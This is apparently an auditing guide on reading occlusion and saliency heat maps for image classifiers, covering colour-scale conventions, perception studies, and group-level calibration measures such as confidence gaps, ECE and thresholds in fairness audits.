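|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion map | Confidence in the fixed class with that place hidden | Confidences | 169 with a 32-pixel patch and 16-pixel stride |
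| Confidence-drop map | Starting confidence minus the occlusion map | Confidences | The same, plus 1 for the starting confidence |
| Label map | The top label with that place hidden | Labels only | The same as for an occlusion map |
| RISE | Average confidence over random masks that leave that place visible | Confidences | 4,000 to 8,000 |
| Patch-score map | Average confidence for patches that contain that place, each shown alone | Confidences | One per patch |
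| Gradient saliency | How fast the class score changes with a tiny change to that pixel, without the sign | Network internals | One, plus a backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted activation at that place in a late layer, with negative totals set to zero | Network internals | One, plus part of a backward pass |

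## Reading lighter and darker regions

The most vivid patch on a heat map catches the eye first, but its meaning depends on what the colours measure. Red can stand for high confidence, for a large fall in confidence or for a strong activation that is neither. An auditor should look for the extremes last:

1. Find out which number the colour holds. It may be a confidence, a change in confidence, a raw class score or, in Grad-CAM, a weighted activation.
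2. Find out which class the map is for. Many tools take the class as a position in the list of labels, and a wrong position produces a normal-looking map for another class.
3. Check which end of the colour scale is high.
4. Look up the starting confidence. If it was 0.92, a cell of 0.30 in an occlusion map marks a fall of 0.62. If a healthy X-ray started at 0.10 for "pneumonia", the same 0.30 marks a rise of 0.20.
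5. Check whether the images being compared share one colour scale.
6. Find the lightest and darkest places, and look at what the image shows there.

If the legend and caption don't answer all of the first five points, the auditor should ask for the numbers used to draw the map. Guessing from the picture is unreliable because published maps and widely used software follow opposite conventions.

### Which end of the scale matters

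In an occlusion map, the places the classifier depends on have the lowest values. In the figure by Zeiler and Fergus, for example, these places are blue.

*Right whale recognition using convolutional neural networks* (2016) uses the opposite convention. Its maps show how much confidence drops when a small black square covers each place, and red marks the largest drops. The network should have relied on callosities, patches of rough skin on a whale's head, but the map showed that it also responded to water and splashes. A reader who expected blue to mark the important places would have thought the water did not matter.

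Software tools differ in the same way. MONAI, an open-source toolkit for medical imaging, has a function that returns a map of the confidences themselves for each class. Its documentation states that "more negative" values mark more important regions. Confidences cannot be negative, so this has to mean lower values, unless the user switches off the conversion from scores to confidences. MathWorks' reference page for *occlusionSensitivity*, the equivalent MATLAB function, describes a confidence-drop map, on which positive values mark regions that count in favour of the class. An auditor who switches between these tools without noticing the difference will read the maps backwards.

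| | MONAI | MATLAB |
|---|---|---|
| Value at a place | Confidence with that place hidden | Original value minus the value with that place hidden |
| Most important places | Lowest values | Highest values |
| Hiding the place changes nothing | Equal to the starting confidence | Zero |
| Also returned | The top class at each position | Nothing |

Neither function returns the starting confidence, so the auditor has to run the classifier on the unaltered image separately. With MONAI, the result may not be comparable with the map. In the development version, the default conversion from scores to confidences depends on the number of colour channels in the image: sigmoid for one channel and softmax for more. A greyscale X-ray has one channel, so MONAI would apply sigmoid even if the classifier had three mutually exclusive classes. For scores of 3, 1 and 0, the map would show 0.95 for the first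 class, whereas softmax gives 0.84. Subtracting that map from a softmax starting confidence would give −0.11 even where hiding part of the image has no effect. The auditor can avoid this by supplying the conversion function, which MONAI allows, or by calculating the starting confidence in the same way as the map.

The previous section's photograph of a dog with a date stamp shows how different the two conventions look. Both maps use the same scale from 0 to 1, with darker symbols for higher values: □ is below 0.2, ░ is 0.2 to 0.4, ▒ is 0.4 to 0.6, ▓ is 0.6 to 0.8 and █ is 0.8 or above.

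| | Occlusion map | Confidence-drop map |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | █ █ █ █ | □ □ □ □ |
| Row 2 | █ ░ ▓ █ | □ ▒ ░ □ |
| Row 3 | █ ▓ █ █ | □ ░ □ □ |
| Row 4 | █ █ █ ▒ | □ □ □ ░ |

In the occlusion map, the dog and the date stamp appear as pale areas on a dark background. The confidence-drop map shows them as dark areas on white, which is easier to read.

The occlusion map is more useful than the confidence-drop map when the system acts on a threshold, because it shows the confidence that remains. If the system accepts "dog" above 0.5, hiding the cell in row 2, column 2 reverses the decision because it leaves a confidence of 0.35. Hiding any other single cell does not reverse it, and hiding the date stamp leaves 0.55. To work this out from the confidence-drop map, the reader has to know the starting confidence and subtract each drop from it.

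### One scale for each image or one for all

Plotting software often stretches every map so that its own lowest value takes one end colour and its own highest value takes the other. With this per-image scaling, the colour at a place depends on:

$$s = \frac{v - v_{\min}}{v_{\max} - v_{\min}}$$

where $v$ is the value at that place and $v_{\min}$ and $v_{\max}$ are the lowest and highest values on the same map. The formula removes the size of the effect, so a map whose largest drop is 0.02 gets the same strongest colour as a map whose largest drop is 0.57.

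Suppose the auditor has a second photograph of a dog, with no date stamp and a starting confidence of 0.99. Hiding a patch of grass in row 3, column 1 lowers the confidence by 0.02. Hiding the cell to its right or the cell below it lowers the confidence by 0.01, and hiding any other cell has no effect. The table shows the confidence-drop maps for both photographs, first with per-image scaling and then on a shared scale from 0 to 0.6. Each shade again covers one fifth of the scale.

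| | First photo, own scale | Second photo, own scale | First photo, shared scale | Second photo, shared scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ | □ □ □ □ |
| Row 2 | □ █ ▒ □ | □ □ □ □ | □ █ ▒ □ | □ □ □ □ |
| Row 3 | □ ▒ □ □ | █ ▒ □ □ | □ ░ □ □ | □ □ □ □ |
| Row 4 | □ □ □ ▓ | ▒ □ □ □ | □ □ □ ▓ | □ □ □ □ |

With per-image scaling, the second map seems to show as much reliance on grass as the first shows on the dog's head. On the shared scale the second map is blank, which matches the numbers better, since hiding any one cell barely changes the answer.

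The classifier may still rely on the grass when the map is blank, because confidence saturates near 1. The fall from 0.99 to 0.97 lowers the log-odds by 1.12, more than hiding the dog cell in row 3, column 3 does in the first photograph. If the starting confidences in a set differ widely, the auditor should also draw the log-odds on a shared scale.

The worked example from MathWorks uses per-image scaling. It draws the map with `imagesc`, which fits the colours to the range of the data, and it does not add a legend. This does little harm in the example, which explains one photograph of a golden retriever. In an audit of 200 photographs, the same code would give every map a bright red region, however small the drops were.

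For occlusion maps, the obvious shared scale is 0 to 1. For confidence-drop maps, the auditor can use the largest drop in the whole set as the upper limit. If one extreme image makes all the other maps pale, it's reasonable to set a smaller upper limit and give every larger drop the end colour, as long as the legend states this. If a tool can only scale each image separately, printing the largest drop under each map restores most of the missing information. Grad-CAM values are not confidences, even on a shared scale.

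### Scales centred on no change

Hiding part of an image can raise the classifier's confidence as well as lower it. A map that shows both needs a diverging colour scale, which has a neutral colour such as white in the middle and a different hue on each side. *Mapping Color to Meaning in Colormap Data Visualizations* (Schloss, Gramazio and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual advice, which is to use a scale that runs between light and dark for data that run from low to high, and a scale with a visible midpoint for data with a meaningful midpoint. The midpoint is zero change in a confidence-drop map and the starting confidence in an occlusion map.

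On a blue-white-red scale, white marks zero only if the limits are the same distance from zero on both sides. In the first dog photograph, the drops run from −0.03 to 0.57. If the software stretches the scale between those two values, white falls at 0.27. The dog cell in row 3, column 2, with a drop of 0.22, is then pale blue, as if hiding it had raised the confidence. With limits of −0.57 and 0.57, zero is white, the dog is red, and the top left cell has a barely visible blue tint.

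A diverging scale isn't always necessary. In the first dog photograph the only negative drop is −0.03, so a scale from white to dark red loses little information if the caption gives that value. A diverging scale is useful when the starting confidence is low, as with "pneumonia" in a healthy X-ray, because the confidence has far more room to rise than to fall. An auditor also needs one when looking for evidence against a class, such as a bandage that lowers the confidence in "cat".

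### What people expect colours to mean

Even with a correct legend, some colour scales are harder to read than others, because people expect certain colours to stand for larger amounts. Schloss and colleagues showed 30 people coloured grids of sightings of imaginary animals and timed how long they took to say whether there were more sightings early or late in the day. The legend gave the larger numbers to the darker colours in half of the trials and to the lighter colours in the other half. People answered correctly 97% of the time, and overall they answered faster when darker meant more. Schloss and colleagues call this the dark-is-more bias.

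The background mattered for some scales. With a plain greyscale, people were faster with "darker means more" on a white background, but this advantage disappeared on a black one. Schloss and colleagues suspected that people see a scale that fades into its background as a film of varying thickness, and take the thicker parts to mean more. They tested this on another 30 people with scales that faded into a black, white or blue background. On dark backgrounds, people were faster when lighter meant more. So an auditor who moves a white-to-black map from a white page to a black slide may change which end of the scale people expect to mean more.

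In those experiments, more opaque colours were also much lighter or darker than the background. In *Understanding the opaque-is-more bias and saturated-is-more bias for colormap data visualizations*, Schoenlein, Sidibe and Schloss (2026) kept lightness constant, removed the legend and asked people which side of a map stood for more. The first experiment had 95 participants and used maps that ran from grey to a vivid blue or green. People chose the more opaque side more often than chance, whether that was the vivid side on a grey background or the grey side on a vivid background. More of them chose the opaque side when it was also the vivid one, which suggests a separate saturated-is-more bias. A second experiment, which described the data only as "measurements", gave the same pattern.

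To separate saturation from opacity, Schoenlein and colleagues put blue-grey maps on a green background and green-grey maps on a blue one. The 46 participants again tended to choose the vivid side. The researchers note that people may have seen the grey as a separate layer beneath the colour, in which case opacity could still explain the choice. The opacity bias is therefore better supported than the saturation bias.

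These biases make occlusion maps easy to misread, because the important places have the lowest values. If high confidence is dark or vivid, most of the picture looks important and the dog looks empty. If the auditor reverses the scale so that low confidence is dark, the dog stands out, but a reader who expects dark to mean more may think confidence is highest there. A confidence-drop map on a white page avoids this conflict, because the largest drop can have the darkest, most opaque and most vivid colour.

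Many heat maps also have a hotspot, a centre surrounded by rings of changing colour, as on a weather map of a storm. The neuroscientist G. D. Schott suggested in 2010 that people would take the centre as the highest value whatever its colour. Sibrel, Rathore and colleagues (2020) tested this with 60 students in *The relation between color and spatial structure for interpreting colormap data visualizations*, using the same timing method. The students answered faster when the legend matched darker colours to higher values, whether the hotspot was dark or light, and the researchers found no sign that people expected the centre to be high.

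In that experiment the hotspot marked the larger numbers only half of the time. When Sibrel and colleagues raised this to 77% for another 30 students, the two expectations cancelled out for light hotspots, and people were no faster with one legend than the other. The hotspot overrode colour only when it was also visually more pronounced, and even then people answered faster for dark hotspots than for light ones. Auditors who look at confidence-drop maps every day always see the hotspot mark a large value, so they may well read the centre of an occlusion map as a large value too, even when it marks the lowest confidence.

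None of these experiments used confidence maps, and most participants were students or online workers. Schloss's and Sibrel's results also concern speed, and a slower answer is not necessarily wrong. *Transparent Risks Revisited* (Matzen, 2025) provides evidence that darkness can change decisions too. Participants saw a map with coloured bands showing the probability that a wildfire would reach each area, with the percentages in a legend, and decided whether to leave a house marked on the map. They earned a bonus for good decisions and had no time limit. In one experiment, dark and light bands alternated, so a dark band could have a lower probability than the light one next to it. People were more likely to leave when the house was in a dark band. A numerical legend is therefore necessary, but it does not fully correct the impression the colours make.

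### Rainbow scales and colour vision

Many heat maps, including MathWorks' golden retriever example, use a rainbow scale called jet, which runs from dark blue through cyan and yellow to dark red. *CMasher* (van der Velden, 2020), a paper on a package of colour scales for scientific plots, explains that people do not perceive equal steps along this scale as equal changes. Green looks brightest, so a band in the middle of the range attracts attention although nothing special happens there. The uneven steps can also create edges that are not in the data.

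The jet colour map is dark at both ends. A common formula for converting colours to grey adds 0.299 of the red value, 0.587 of the green and 0.114 of the blue. On a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), it gives about 0.06 for jet's lowest value, 0.79 for its middle value and 0.15 for its highest. A black-and-white printout of a jet map therefore shows the lowest and highest confidences as nearly black, and middling confidences as the brightest.

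Van der Velden acknowledges that jet, a rainbow scale, makes neighbouring values easier to tell apart than any scale in the package does. Schloss and colleagues cite earlier work in which people were better at identifying specific values when the hue varied, and better at seeing the shape of a surface when the lightness changed steadily in one direction. Some researchers have therefore recommended scales that vary hue and also change lightness steadily. Viridis, which runs from dark purple through green to yellow, is a common choice. Its standard form shows high values in yellow, so an auditor who wants large drops to be dark would need to reverse it.

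Colour-vision deficiency is another reason to avoid jet, which van der Velden describes as unsuitable for people who have it. The condition is common enough to matter for audit teams. Schoenlein and colleagues recruited 330 people for their four experiments and excluded 35, about one in ten, for atypical colour vision, based on an online test and the participants' own reports. A scale with a steady change in lightness still works for most of these readers because they can order the values without distinguishing the hues. For a diverging scale, blue and orange are safer than green and red. Printing the numbers in the cells avoids the problem and is practical for a grid as small as 4 by 4.

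### Maps laid over photographs

Software often blends a heat map with the photograph so that the reader can see which object lies under each colour. If the map has value $m$ at a pixel, the photograph has brightness $x$ and the map's opacity is $\alpha$, the screen shows:

$$c = \alpha m + (1 - \alpha)x$$

In a half-transparent overlay, $\alpha$ is 0.5. With a greyscale map, a value of 0.8 appears as 0.50 over a pixel of brightness 0.2 and as 0.85 over a pixel of brightness 0.9. A map value of 0.1 over the brighter pixel also appears as 0.50, so it looks identical to 0.8 over the darker one.

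This is a serious problem when an auditor compares photographs of lighter- and darker-skinned people. Suppose a classifier gives both faces the same confidences, and the map uses lighter shades for higher values. The overlay on the lighter face will look brighter everywhere, and a viewer may conclude that the classifier is more confident about lighter-skinned people. If darker shades stand for higher values, the viewer may conclude the opposite. The overlay can also hide a real difference, since a low value on one face and a high value on the other may appear as the same shade.

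Coloured overlays have the same fault, because the formula applies to red, green and blue separately. Pure red at half opacity over a light skin tone with red, green and blue values of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 gives 0.95, 0.40 and 0.35, a pinkish red. Over a dark skin tone of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.15, it gives 0.65, 0.10 and 0.08, a dark red. On the jet scale, dark red stands for a higher value than pure red, so the same map value seems higher on the darker face. A legend drawn in solid colours doesn't help, because it shows that value as pure red, which appears on neither face.

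Matzen's third experiment, which repeated the alternating bands on a dark base map instead of a light one, shows that the background can influence decisions as well as appearances. People were more likely to leave a house in a light band when the base map was dark than when it was light, although the legend gave the same probabilities on both maps. For dark bands, the base map made no significant difference. Matzen notes that the dark map changed both the contrast of the bands and their overall darkness, so the experiment cannot separate their effects.

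The map should go beside the photograph, at the same size, with a legend that gives the numbers. All the maps being compared should have the same colour scale and plain background. If readers find it hard to match places between the two pictures, the auditor can draw a thin outline of the face or object on the map. The auditor can also draw a contour line on the photograph at a stated value, such as a drop of 0.2. The line marks a place without tinting the skin around it, but it needs a colour that is visible on every photograph.

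### Smooth maps from coarse grids

Most heat maps start as a small grid of numbers, which MathWorks lets users display in three ways. "Nearest" fills each block of the enlarged map with the closest measured value, "bicubic" fits smooth curves between the values, and "none" leaves the grid at its original size. The bicubic map looks more precise, but most of its values are estimates.

In the dog example, hiding the date stamp gave a drop of 0.37, and hiding the cell above it gave 0.00. A smooth enlargement fills the space between their centres with intermediate values, so the colour spreads out of the corner and fades gradually, although the auditor never measured a drop of 0.2 there. Bicubic curves can also go beyond the measured range. The drops in the fourth column, from top to bottom, are 0.00, 0.01, 0.00 and 0.37. Halfway between the second and third cells, the usual formula gives:

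$$\frac{-0.00 + 9(0.01) + 9(0.00) - 0.37}{16} \approx -0.02$$

On a diverging scale, this would appear as a faint band where hiding that part of the image seems to raise the confidence, even though no measurement in that column is negative. For an audit, "nearest" interpolation is better because the visible blocks show how coarse the test was.

Blocks can also mislead if the patches overlapped, since each value is then an average over several patch positions. By default, MONAI smooths at this stage too. It darkens the centre of each patch fully and the edges hardly at all, and gives more weight to the centre when averaging overlapping patches. A soft edge in its maps may therefore come from the shape of the patch rather than the object in the image.

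### Whether a map seems to fit the object

Readers often describe a heat map as matching or not matching the object in the photograph. Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, tested how much this judgement depends on the display. They made Grad-CAM maps for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs and chose imperfect matches. Some maps extended well beyond the object, some covered only a small part of it, and some overlapped it partially.

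Each of 90 participants saw one type of display for 60 photographs. A third saw a mask, which shows or hides each place according to a cut-off value, a third saw contour lines, and a third saw a continuous heat map. For each photograph, participants saw nine versions of the same map with different display settings, such as the cut-off for a mask or the values at which a heat map's colours begin and end. They picked all the versions that they thought captured the object faithfully. All nine versions came from the same numbers, so if display settings made no difference, participants would have accepted all of them or none.

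On average, people accepted 3.59 of the nine versions when the map spilled beyond the object and 2.41 when it covered too little. For maps that spilled over, the averages were 4.24 with contours, 3.90 with heat maps and 2.63 with masks. The type of display made little difference when the map and the object hardly overlapped, but it mattered more as the overlap increased. For each 0.1 increase in overlap, measured as the area the map and object share divided by the total area they cover together, people accepted about 0.85 more versions with contours, 0.80 more with heat maps and 0.44 more with masks.

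Zhao and colleagues suggest that contours and heat maps let people dismiss the weaker parts of a map as unimportant, whereas a mask shows every visible place as equally important. The difference between contours and heat maps was not significant, though people found contours more mentally demanding. For heat maps, the value at which the colours begin seemed to have the strongest influence. Raising it removes the faint outer parts of the map, which makes a map that spreads too far look like a better match. An auditor should therefore fix the colour limits before looking at the maps and use the same limits for the whole set. Otherwise, the auditor can easily adjust each map until it matches what they expected.

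The study used only Grad-CAM maps from one network, and its participants were students and online workers with little or no known background in AI. They judged whether a map fitted an object (plausibility), not whether the classifier had used that object (faithfulness). Still, their tolerance for maps that spill beyond the object is worrying for audits. A map that covers both a horse and the watermark beside it is the kind they were more willing to accept, but the classifier may be relying on the watermark. An auditor looking for shortcuts should examine the coloured areas outside the object first.

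## Reporting average confidence for each group

A confidence map covers only one image, so auditors check for unequal treatment by averaging a classifier's confidence over groups of images, such as photographs of lighter- and darker-skinned people, and comparing the results. A difference between the averages doesn't prove unequal treatment, and the classifier can be wrong far more often about one group even when the averages are the same.

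### Mean confidence and the confidence gap

For a group $g$ of $n_g$ images, let $p_i$ be the confidence on image $i$, and let $c_i$ be 1 if the classifier's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The group's mean confidence, its accuracy and its confidence gap are:

$$\bar p_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} p_i, \qquad a_g = \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} c_i, \qquad \text{gap}_g = \bar p_g - a_g$$

If a group has a mean confidence of 0.85 and an accuracy of 80%, the gap is +5 points, so the classifier is overconfident for that group. A negative gap means it is underconfident.

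The auditor can average the confidence in the top class, the true class or one fixed class. Suppose a group contains six photographs of dogs and four of cats, and the classifier has only those two classes. It labels nine photographs correctly, each with a confidence of 0.9, and mistakes one dog for a cat with a confidence of 0.8. The three averages are quite different:

| Confidence averaged | Mean | Figure to compare it with |
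|---|---|---|
| Top class | 0.89 | Accuracy, 90% |
| True class | 0.83 | The same average for another group |
| "Dog" for every image | 0.51 | Share of dogs in the group, 60% |

Only the top-class average belongs in the confidence gap. The true-class average drops with every mistake, so it mixes confidence with accuracy. Suppose a two-class classifier gives every answer a confidence of 0.8 and is right 80% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its true-class average is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. Subtracting the accuracy from this average would make the classifier look underconfident by 12 percentage points.

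A classifier's average confidence in a fixed class should match how common that class is in the group, so it should often differ between groups. Dominique, Lam and colleagues (2025) studied skin-cancer classifiers on 10,982 images of skin lesions in *On the Role of Calibration in Algorithmic Fairness Benchmarking*. About 1.3% of the lesions from people under 50 were melanomas, compared with 3.4% of those from older people. A calibrated classifier would therefore give "melanoma" an average confidence of about 0.013 in the younger group and 0.034 in the older one. A classifier with the same average in both groups would be miscalibrated for at least one of them.

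A group's average confidence can also be a score that none of its images received. In *Color-Theoretic Experiments to Understand Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images*, Muthukumar tested DEX, an open-source classifier that gives each face a score between 0 and 1 for "male". It correctly classified 78.0% of darker-skinned women and 96.7% of lighter-skinned women. Almost all the lighter-skinned women had scores close to 0, while nearly all the darker-skinned women had scores close to either 0 or 1. If every score were exactly 0 or 1, the average "male" score for darker-skinned women would be 0.22, a score that none of them would have. Average top-class confidence would be 1 for both groups, so reporting it would show no difference between them.

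### Equal confidence, unequal accuracy

Suppose a classifier has a mean top-class confidence of 0.90 for both group A and group B. It correctly classifies 90% of the 1,000 images in A but only 75% of the 100 images in B. The confidence gap (mean confidence minus accuracy) is therefore 0 for A and +15 points for B. People who rely on the confidence would trust the answers for B too much.

Because B is a small group, the auditor should check whether its low accuracy could be due to chance. The usual approximate 95% interval for accuracy is:

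$$a_g \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a_g(1 - a_g)}{n_g}}$$

This gives an interval of about 2 points either way for A, or 88% to 92%, and about 8.5 points either way for B, or 66.5% to 83.5%. If we ignore the small uncertainty in mean confidence, B's confidence gap is between 6.5 and 23.5 points, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain. Narrowing B's interval to 2 points either way would take about 1,800 images.

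The formula is unreliable when a group is very small or its accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a classifier labels all 20 images in a group correctly, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the accuracy were known exactly. The Wilson interval, which most statistics packages include, gives about 84% to 100%.

A classifier can be less confident about one group and still be overconfident about it, which an auditor comparing only the average confidences could miss. In Buolamwini and Gebru's *Gender Shades* audit, IBM's product was less confident about darker-skinned women than about lighter-skinned faces, but it misclassified 34.7% of the darker-skinned women, so its accuracy for them was about 65%. If the lowest confidence it gave them was 0.75, its mean confidence was at least 10 points above its accuracy. The benchmark had 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three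 African and three European countries, and about 270 showed darker-skinned women. The interval for their accuracy is therefore about 6 points either way, which is too narrow to explain the gap.

These figures, published in 2018, may not hold for current products. *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021) tested Amazon's and Microsoft's products on the same benchmark, along with an open-source classifier that the researchers trained. The open-source classifier came closer to the *Gender Shades* pattern than the two commercial products. On MORPH, another collection of face photographs, all three were least accurate for African-American women.

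### Several images of the same person

The interval formula assumes that the images are independent. If the 100 images in group B show only 10 people, the classifier may get most images of one person right and most images of another wrong. Ten photographs of one person then provide much less information than photographs of ten people. A common correction divides the number of images by a factor that depends on the number of images per person, $m$, and on how strongly the results for one person agree, $\rho$, which is between 0 and 1:

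$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

With 10 images per person and a $\rho$ of 0.5, the 100 images give about as much information as 18 independent ones. The interval for B's accuracy widens from 8.5 points either way to about 20 points either way, so it runs from 55% to 95%. It now includes 90%, so the auditor can no longer claim that the classifier is overconfident for this group.

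Auditors rarely know $\rho$, but they can avoid estimating it by using a clustered bootstrap, which resamples people instead of images. From a set of 70 people, the auditor draws 70 at random, allowing repeats, and takes all the images of each person drawn. The auditor then recalculates the gap and repeats the process a few thousand times. The spread of the results gives the interval.

### Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

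A group's confidence gap can be zero even if its confidences are wrong. Suppose a group has 200 images. The classifier gives 100 of them a confidence of 0.95 and gets 85 right, and gives the other 100 a confidence of 0.65 and gets 75 right. The group's mean confidence is 0.80 and its accuracy is 80%, so the gap is zero, because overconfidence on one half cancels underconfidence on the other.

A reliability diagram for the group shows the problem, with one point 10 percentage points below the diagonal and another 10 percentage points above it. If the auditor draws the diagrams for all the groups on the same axes, each point needs an interval and a count. A group of 100 images spread evenly over ten bins has only ten images per point, so at 80% accuracy the interval is about 25 percentage points either way.

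Expected calibration error (ECE) summarises the diagram in one number. It is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighted by the number of images in each. If $B_m$ is bin number $m$ of $M$, and $N$ is the number of images:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

In the example, ECE is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.10. The maximum calibration error, the largest distance in any one bin, is also 0.10. ECE is never smaller than the size of the confidence gap, but it has no sign. A table therefore needs both ECE and the confidence gap, since overconfidence and underconfidence harm people in different ways.

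ECE also tends to be higher for small groups, even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. In a bin of ten images with a confidence of 0.8, the classifier will often get 7 or 9 right instead of 8, and each deviation adds to the ECE. With ten bins of ten images, all at around 0.8, chance alone produces an ECE of about 0.10. With 100 images in each bin, it produces about 0.03. To compare a small group with a large one, the auditor can repeatedly draw random samples of the small group's size from the large group and calculate each sample's ECE.

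The calculation itself can create a difference between groups, as in *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (Biswas, 2026), which examines a detector that estimates the probability that a video frame is fake. An earlier version reported significant differences in calibration by gender, age and skin appearance, but these came from the way the software sorted tied scores.

The software sorted the frames by score and cut the list into 15 bins of equal size. When scores were tied, it kept the frames in their original order, with all the real frames together and all the fake ones together. If a detector gives every frame a score of 0.8, and 80% of the frames are fake, it is perfectly calibrated and its ECE should be 0. But a fifth of the bins contain only real frames, and each is off by 0.8, while the rest contain only fake frames, and each is off by 0.2. The calculated ECE is 0.2 × 0.8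 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.32. In one of Biswas's own cases, the correct value was 0.008 and the software gave 0.268.

Ties are common because some methods of correcting a classifier's calibration map many different scores to the same value. Biswas fixed the problem by breaking ties at random. The measured error of every subgroup then fell by a factor of two to four. The new audit compared the ECE of the worst subgroup with the ECE of all the frames together, and calculated the intervals by resampling people:

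| Groups compared by | Worst subgroup's ECE minus overall ECE | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gender | +0.012 | −0.006 to +0.019 |
| Age | +0.045 | −0.018 to +0.062 |
| Ethnicity | +0.030 | −0.096 to +0.053 |
| Skin appearance | +0.011 | −0.015 to +0.018 |

All four intervals include zero, so the audit detected no difference. The test data contained 11,190 frames but only 70 people, which is too few to rule out an age difference as large as 0.06. The positive values in the middle column are weak evidence of unfairness, because picking the worst of several noisy subgroups tends to give a positive number even if all of them are equally well calibrated.

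### Different mixes of classes

Groups can have different average confidence even when a classifier treats them the same. Suppose a classifier has a mean confidence of 0.95 on an easy class and 0.65 on a hard one, whichever group the image belongs to. In group C, 80% of the images are easy, so its mean is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.65 = 0.89. In group D, only 40% are easy, so its mean is 0.77. The difference of 0.12 comes entirely from the mix of images.

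A group-by-class table makes this visible. With 500 images in each group, and the number of images in brackets, it looks like this:

| | Easy class | Hard class | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group C | 0.95 (400) | 0.65 (100) | 0.89 |
| Group D | 0.95 (200) | 0.65 (300) | 0.77 |

The auditor can compare the groups with a single number by averaging each group's class averages, using the same class weights for both. Across the two groups, 60% of the images are easy, so the easy class gets a weight of 60% and the other class 40%. This gives an average confidence of 0.83 for both groups.

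The adjusted figure does not prove the classifier is fair. If the hard class is hard because the developer collected few training images of it, people in group D still get less certain answers. The auditor should therefore report both the plain and adjusted averages and explain why one class is harder.

When there are many groups and classes, the table is easier to read as a heat map, where each cell represents one group and one class instead of a place in an image. The colour is most useful for showing the confidence gap, on a scale centred on zero, with the value and the number of images printed in each cell. With 6 groups and 10 classes, about three of the 60 cells will have a 95% interval that excludes zero even if the classifier is perfectly calibrated. An auditor should therefore confirm the gap in the darkest cell on new images before reporting it.

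A table can only reveal problems in the groups that the auditor included. Dominique and colleagues used a method that searches for miscalibrated groups without a preset list of groups. A second model learns to predict the classifier's errors from details such as age, sex, the site of the lesion and the hospital. The method then tests those predictions on images that the second model has not seen. The researchers also shuffle one detail at a time among the images. If shuffling the ages weakens the evidence of miscalibration, age helps to identify the people whose risk the classifier gets wrong.

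Dominique and colleagues applied this method to the winner of a 2020 melanoma-detection contest, which combines 90 sets of network weights. On the contest's images, the classifier overestimated risk much more than it underestimated it. Apart from the risk estimate, age was the most important factor. The researchers set the tolerance for miscalibration at zero, so with enough images the test would detect miscalibration in almost any real classifier. The result therefore shows where to look for miscalibration, but not how large the error is at each age.

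They also tested the classifier on 603 lesions with a recorded skin type and did not find skin type to be a strong factor. That result provides very little information about darker skin, because only 22 of the lesions were from people with skin type IV, on a scale where VI is the darkest, and none were from people with types V or VI.

### Thresholds and the spread of confidence

Two groups can have the same average confidence but different spreads. Suppose every image in group E has a confidence of 0.80, while half the images in group F have 1.0 and half have 0.6. Both groups average 0.80. If a system accepts answers with confidence above 0.7 and sends the rest to a person for review, it accepts every answer in group E but only half of those in group F. With a threshold of 0.9, it accepts none in group E and still half in group F. The auditor therefore needs to report the share of images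 in each group with confidence above the threshold the system uses.

*Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi et al., 2025) shows how a company could exploit a confidence threshold. A lender could secretly lower its model's confidence for applicants it wants to avoid. The system would then send them to a slow manual review, and the lender could blame uncertainty instead of openly rejecting them.

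To test this, they trained a network to sort photographs of faces into 12 age groups and calibrated it. They then retrained it to be less confident about white men only, without changing its answers. The training target for these faces gave the correct age group a confidence of only about 0.22 and split the rest equally among the other 11. Accuracy on all the faces barely changed, from 56.9% to 57.0%, and accuracy on white men stayed at about 62%, so an audit of accuracy would have missed the change. But ECE rose from 0.067 to 0.173, and in the range of confidence that the retraining had targeted, confidence and accuracy differed by 33 points.

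Calibration can reveal this kind of manipulation only if the auditor's images include enough people from the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection became less reliable as they removed those people from the test data. Even a clear result does not prove intent, because a classifier can be underconfident by accident. A dishonest company could also show the auditor a different model from the one it uses. To prevent this, Rabanser and colleagues propose a cryptographic proof that the confidences come from the model in use, without revealing the model itself. They estimate that this would take 333 seconds for each face, or almost four days for 1,000 faces.

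If confidence is spread differently in each group, an auditor may suggest a separate threshold for each. Stothers, Xu and colleagues tried this in *Fitzpatrick Thresholding for Skin Image Segmentation*, using networks that mark the pixels showing psoriasis, a skin disease, in a photograph. They measured success with the Dice score, which is 1 when the marked area matches a dermatologist's exactly and 0 when the two do not overlap. A separate threshold raised one network's score from 0.475 to 0.590 for the darkest skin type, but lowered it from 0.691 to 0.657 for the lighter type IV.

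The improvement for the darkest skin is large but weakly supported, because only 16 of the 754 photographs showed type VI skin. Stothers and colleagues used about 30% of the data to choose the thresholds and 40% to test them, so they chose the type VI threshold from about five photographs and tested it on about six. They also note that separate thresholds are harder to justify when a system labels whole images. Lowering a group's threshold for "disease" finds more of the people who are ill but also raises more false alarms. If a disease is more common in one group than in another, a classifier generally cannot be perfectly calibrated for both groups and also have equal error rates.

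Rafe and Das (2026), in *Socio-Conformal Calibration in Complex Survey Data*, found that using a separate threshold for each group can widen the gap between groups. They worked with survey answers instead of images. Their method predicts a set of possible answers for each person and uses a threshold to make the sets large enough to include the true answer 90% of the time. With one threshold for everyone, this rate was on average 13.5 percentage points higher in the best-served of 12 groups than in the worst-served. With separate thresholds, the gap was 14.7 points. The increase was small and varied a lot between repetitions, but the result doesn't support the idea that separate thresholds make a system fairer.

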